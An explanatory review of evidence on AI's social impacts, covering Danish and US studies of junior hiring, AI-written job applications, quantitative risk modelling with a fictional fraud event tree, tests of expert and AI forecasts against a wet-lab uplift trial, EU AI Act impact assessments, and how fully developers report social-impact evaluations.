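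The overall trend in Denmark is similar, with young workers' share of employment falling by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard disagree that AI explains this, because the fall was no greater at workplaces that encourage chatbots. The largest extra fall at those workplaces compatible with their data is a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, adoption explains at most $0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14$ points, less than a quarter of the decline.

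Newer Danish data give a different result. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, follows firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and compares each firm's employment with its earlier trend. Relative to non-adopters, employment at these firms was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole gap comes from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which recruited less but did not lay off more. Employment in AI-exposed occupations fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. The method relies on the earlier trend being a good forecast, and a small firm that was growing unusually fast when it adopted AI might have slowed down anyway.

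Both Danish results can be right if most of the effect came in 2025, after Humlum and Vestergaard's data end. The effect would also be easy to miss in an average over workplaces of all sizes. The two results roughly agree on how much adoption explains. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in AI-exposed industries to adoption, though they measure total employment and not young workers' share. On this evidence, AI is reducing hiring at some firms, but most of the decline in exposed work either has another cause or comes from AI in some way other than firms' own adoption. For instance, a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to replace them soon. AI probably accounts for some of the American 19%, but that figure is a poor estimate of AI's effect.

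Other studies of firms differ on total employment. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, used spending data from more than 21,000 US firms and found that headcount at firms that adopted AI grew by about 10% over two years, with all of the growth among the heaviest spenders. These firms were already growing faster and were more likely to have venture capital, so the result may only show that expanding firms are more likely to buy AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) handles this problem better by using purchasing schedules that firms had fixed beforehand, so the timing of adoption depends less on their hiring plans. In this study, firms that adopted AI hired fewer early-career workers from outside, with no rise in departures, and shifted demand towards experienced staff.

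Firms can also grow while hiring fewer junior workers. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) separate a firm-wide productivity effect from changes in the tasks each type of worker does. A firm that becomes more productive may need more workers overall but fewer of those whose tasks AI has taken over. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* judges the evidence inconclusive and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That assessment still seems right for whole economies, but it now looks too cautious for junior hiring at firms that adopt AI.

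### Adoption and time saved

Surveys help to explain why effects on whole economies are hard to find. In late 2024 Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 41% of Danish workers in exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work when their employer did nothing to promote it, but only 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and trained staff, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. The 41% and 93% figures include people who tried a chatbot only once, which is unlikely to change a person's career.

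At the workplaces that did all three, 19% of workers said that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. These estimates may be too high, as those of METR's programmers were, and even accurate estimates do not measure how people used the time they saved.

Of the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. AI creates some of this other work. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involve checking its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Earnings grew no faster for people who reported saving more than an hour a day, and 97.7% of all users reported no effect on their pay. These workers may well be producing more, but that would not appear in pay records.

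### Why individual gains do not add up

Some of what one person gains from AI comes at other people's expense. Suppose 50 people apply for five jobs, so that each has a 10% chance. One of them uses AI to write a better letter, and her chance rises to 20%. A trial that gave AI to one applicant at a time would find a ten-point gain for each, which adds up to five extra jobs across all 50. But there are still only five jobs, so if everyone uses AI, the average chance is still 10%.

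Employers may end up worse off than before. Galdin and Silbert (2025) explain in *Making Talk Cheap* that a carefully written letter used to be informative because it took skill and effort. They study Freelancer.com, a website where employers post jobs and freelancers bid for them. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive around 60 applications within minutes, so any clue to quality beyond the price is valuable. Once anyone can produce a tailored letter with almost no effort, a good one no longer distinguishes an applicant.

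Experiments have measured some of this loss. Columbia Business School reports that generative AI made evaluators 4% to 9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations, because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters care little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put more value on good letters written by people. A study that scored only the letters would have recorded a benefit, even though applicants gained no interviews and recruiters learned less from the letters.

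Spillovers also distort difference-in-differences, which measures only the gap between two groups. If ten firms adopt AI and each takes customers from one of ten rivals that don't, each adopter might hire five people and each rival lose five. The method would then give an effect of ten jobs per adopter, although total employment hasn't changed. If all twenty firms instead cut five jobs each because of AI, the estimate would be zero despite the loss of a hundred jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such hidden effects. The 11 occupations they studied kept a stable share of about 20% of all Danish hours and earnings, and 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their pay. These results are reassuring for workers in general, but the checks could miss harm to young workers, who make up only about 8% of the workers concerned.

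Among Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% said AI had created new work for them, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. A study of how much time students save would not count this work.

Comparing whole regions instead of individuals would capture more of these effects, since many of the people who gain or lose from each other's AI use live in the same place. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a rough attempt at this by grouping US states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest. But the heavy-use states may also have more of the technology employers that overhired during the pandemic, and graduates in one state can apply for jobs in another.

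## Forecasts and formal impact assessments

Field studies can measure an effect only after it has happened. By the time American payroll records showed a gap in young people's employment, several years of graduates had already looked for work, and a retraining scheme would have come too late for some of them. But a government that funded one in early 2023 would have been guessing, and might have wasted the money. Researchers call this the evidence dilemma. Early action may prove unnecessary, but waiting for proof may let the harm happen. The dilemma is worst for rare and severe harms, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, because collecting field data on them would mean waiting for them to occur.

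Prospective risk analysis is meant for such harms. US aviation regulators require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can state AI's risks nearly that precisely.

### From scenarios to numbers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt these methods to general-purpose AI. They start with scenario analysis. Analysts list who might cause harm, whom they might target and by what means, then use past incidents and expert advice to choose which combinations to study. For cyberattacks, there were 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those where AI would help the attacker. This leaves a handful of concrete scenarios, which don't have probabilities yet. Any harm that nobody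 thought of will be missing from every later step.

An event tree turns one of these scenarios into a calculation. It begins with a triggering event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. Analysts estimate the probability of each branch, given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply along each path to get the probability of each ending. Splitting a scenario into more steps makes each one easier to estimate and shows where an attacker is most likely to fail. But if experts imagine different routes when estimating different steps, the result may not describe any attack that could really happen.

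Where no data exist for a branch, analysts can use the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert judgement. In the version that Murray and colleagues use, experts make their own estimates, discuss them as a group and revise them, and then the results are combined. For every quantity, each expert gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. To estimate AI's contribution, the experts judge how likely an attack would be to succeed if the attacker had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, so that analysts can later convert a new model's score into a risk estimate without calling the panel back. However, benchmark scores are often a poor guide to what people can do with a model. Murray and colleagues consider uplift studies more comprehensive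 evidence, but too expensive and too quickly out of date to use for every model.

They also ran a small check on their reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This shows the expert read the estimates carefully, but not that the other nine were right.

### A worked example: AI-assisted fraud

The numbers in this example are fictional. Suppose that criminals without AI send a million scam messages a year in some country.

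| Step | Chance, given the step before | Messages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals send a message | | 1,000,000 |
| It gets past the spam filter | 20% | 200,000 |
| The recipient replies | 5% | 10,000 |
| The recipient sends money | 10% | 1,000 |
| The bank fails to stop the payment | 50% | 500 |

A message therefore has a 0.05% chance of success. If the average loss is $4,000, the expected annual loss is

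$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005 \times 4{,}000 = 2 \text{ million dollars.}$$

Now suppose the criminals use AI, which multiplies their chance of success by an uplift ratio between 0.7 and 2.4, with a best estimate of 1.3. That range is about as wide as the one from the Active Site trial's pooled analysis. A ratio below 1 is possible, for instance if filters recognise AI-written messages more easily. The best estimate of the loss becomes $2.6 million, with a range of $1.4 million to $4.8 million from the uncertainty about uplift alone.

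The number of attempts and the average loss are uncertain too. Say that each could be off by a factor of 1.25 in either direction, while uplift could be off by a factor of 1.85. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, they combine into an overall factor $F$:

$$\ln F = \sqrt{(\ln 1.85)^2 + (\ln 1.25)^2 + (\ln 1.25)^2} \approx \ln 2.0$$

The annual loss could then be anywhere from $1.3 million to $5.2 million. Murray and colleagues do this step with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of combinations of values from the ranges and multiplies the values in each.

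The same sum shows which study would be most useful:

| What a new study establishes | Range of annual losses |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $1.3 million to $5.2 million |
| The exact number of attempts | $1.3 million to $5.0 million |
| The exact average loss | $1.3 million to $5.0 million |
| An uplift ratio between 1.0 and 1.7 | $1.7 million to $3.9 million |

Even an imperfect uplift study is more useful than knowing either of the other quantities exactly. Researchers could have some people write scam messages with AI and others without it, then count how many volunteers each set of messages deceives. Ranges shrink only with the square root of the number of participants, so narrowing a range of 0.7 to 2.4 down to 1.0 to 1.7 would take more than five times as many people.

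The ranking depends on how uncertain each number is. AI may also let criminals send far more messages, and if nobody knew whether it had doubled the number or multiplied it by twenty, counting attempts would come first. For this reason, Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attempts separately from the chance that each succeeds. Their companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks, using panels of human experts and panels of language models. It also breaks down how much each factor adds to the uncertainty.

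An event tree suits fraud because fraud consists of separate attempts that succeed or fail. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. A slow decline in junior hiring has no obvious triggering event to start the tree from.

### Forecasts tested against a result

The experts' estimates in an event tree are forecasts, and researchers rarely get to check such forecasts against a good experiment. The Active Site trial of novices in the laboratory offered a chance. Before the results were out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median answers:

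| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was small, so its results are also uncertain. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, and five among 76 with about 3% to 15%. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group may have been close to the truth. The forecast of 27% for the AI group and the superforecasters' 16% were both too high by more than chance can explain.

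Virologists did worst at predicting work they know well. The groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance, but the result fits a larger study. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined 53,298 forecasts of research findings, with results available for 66 of the 100 projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, and expertise in the field didn't make them more accurate. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Still, the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large, so an expert panel is better than nothing when a decision can't wait.

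Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. A modest revision was sensible because the trial was small and tested only novices.

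The spread of the forecasters' answers was far larger than the revision. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, so some of the agreement may come from people moving towards the group.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Under that scenario, their median estimate of the outbreak risk slightly more than doubled, to 0.7%. If all the risk came from novices like those in the trial, the fivefold uplift should have raised it about fivefold. The forecasters evidently think that much of the risk comes from other sources, and the question did include accidental releases from laboratories. They predicted a success rate with AI of 7%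 for a real repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy are harder to check and, for now, harder to reconcile. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Better predictions of benchmark scores would therefore resolve little of this disagreement.

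### Could AI forecasts stand in for trials?

AI models can also make forecasts, in minutes and for very little money. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. A model trained on a study's results could repeat them instead of forecasting, so Vivalt used only results that first appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff and gave the models no internet access.

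In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) found that ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation looked as good as those from standard methods when they asked it to "predict" past periods. But its forecasts of future inflation were largely inaccurate and out of date.

The models in Vivalt's study did well. The newest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the true result fell inside the model's 80% range 75% to 83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the range was wider.

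These forecasts cannot yet replace trials for measuring AI's own effects. Astra's average error is 0.098 standard deviations, about as large as the effect of giving up AI for two weeks on loneliness, so a typical forecast could not show whether such an effect exists. A few papers with surprising results account for much of the error, and surprising results are the main reason to run a trial. The sample may also make the models look more accurate than they are, because Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from those plans remained after matching and screening.

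Vivalt doesn't propose abandoning trials. A forecast is useful when a decision is due before any trial could finish, because it only needs to be more accurate than an official's best guess. It can also help researchers choose what to test, since a trial is more useful on a question where the models' predictions are very uncertain than on one where they are already reliable.

### What organisations have to write down

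A formal impact assessment sets out the effects an organisation expects from an AI system and what the organisation will do about them. ISO/IEC 42005, which the standards bodies ISO (2025) and IEC (2025) published in May 2025, gives guidance on writing one. Organisations that follow it identify, evaluate and document how a system and its foreseeable applications could affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when in a system's life to do this and how to connect the assessment to the organisation's wider risk management. It applies to users of AI systems as well as their developers.

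Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a narrower assessment from certain organisations that use "high-risk" AI, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services. Each organisation must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected and what specific harms those people face. It must also describe how staff will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

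None of this is binding yet. The duty was to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Article 113* as amended, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment also lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire to simplify the work.

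Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied since August 2025 and which the EU has been able to enforce since August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Murray and colleagues list the systemic risks it names as cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the list does not include lost jobs or lost skills.

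An assessment like the one in Article 27 works best when a system has one purpose. A city that buys software to rank housing applications can say who the applicants are and how a wrong ranking could harm them. A chatbot's developer can't do this for every customer. If the city uses a chatbot instead, it knows who the applicants are but not how the model was trained, and the developer may replace the model a few months later. Staff may also start using the chatbot to draft rejection letters or summarise medical evidence, which the original assessment didn't cover.

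Assessments of single uses also miss effects that add up across many uses. If a thousand employers each hire one fewer junior worker because of AI, every one of them could truthfully report a negligible effect on employment in its own assessment.

### Who holds the evidence

Assessors need facts about the model as well as its use, and many of these are available only from its developer. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most by outsiders. They scored how much detail these gave on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant nothing reported, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation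 of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand and interpret the results.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They searched for third-party evaluations topic by topic, so each one was bound to contain something on its topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it omitted.

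The average score for detail on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The score for detail on bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by mid-2025, then recovered to 1.09 the next quarter. Some quarters include only a few models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies, including Meta, Google and Anthropic, so the arrival of less open developers can't fully explain the trend.

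In ten interviews, people from companies and nonprofits that build models gave several reasons for omissions in their evaluations and reporting. One was that few good methods exist for evaluating privacy and the treatment of data workers. Other omissions were deliberate. One company interviewee said that evaluations tend to happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same interviewee said that bias is something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Another interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies prefer to report nothing.

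Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail a report gave, not the quality of the evaluation, so a thorough account of a badly designed test could score 3. They also left out effects on society such as inequality and labour market changes, and their search ended in October 2025, before the current generation of models.

Outsiders can test a public chatbot for bias without the developer's help, but they can't find out what the people who labelled its data earned or how much electricity its training used. Even developers sometimes struggle to work out the electricity use, because some data-centre operators won't tell them where the computers are. Developers also hold the records of ordinary use, including any signs of how often criminals try to use a model for fraud. Reuel and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith, standard reporting templates,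 and secure systems for reporting energy use. Legal protection would ease the fear of bad publicity or lawsuits, but a company that sees no commercial reason to measure something would probably still do so only if the law required it.
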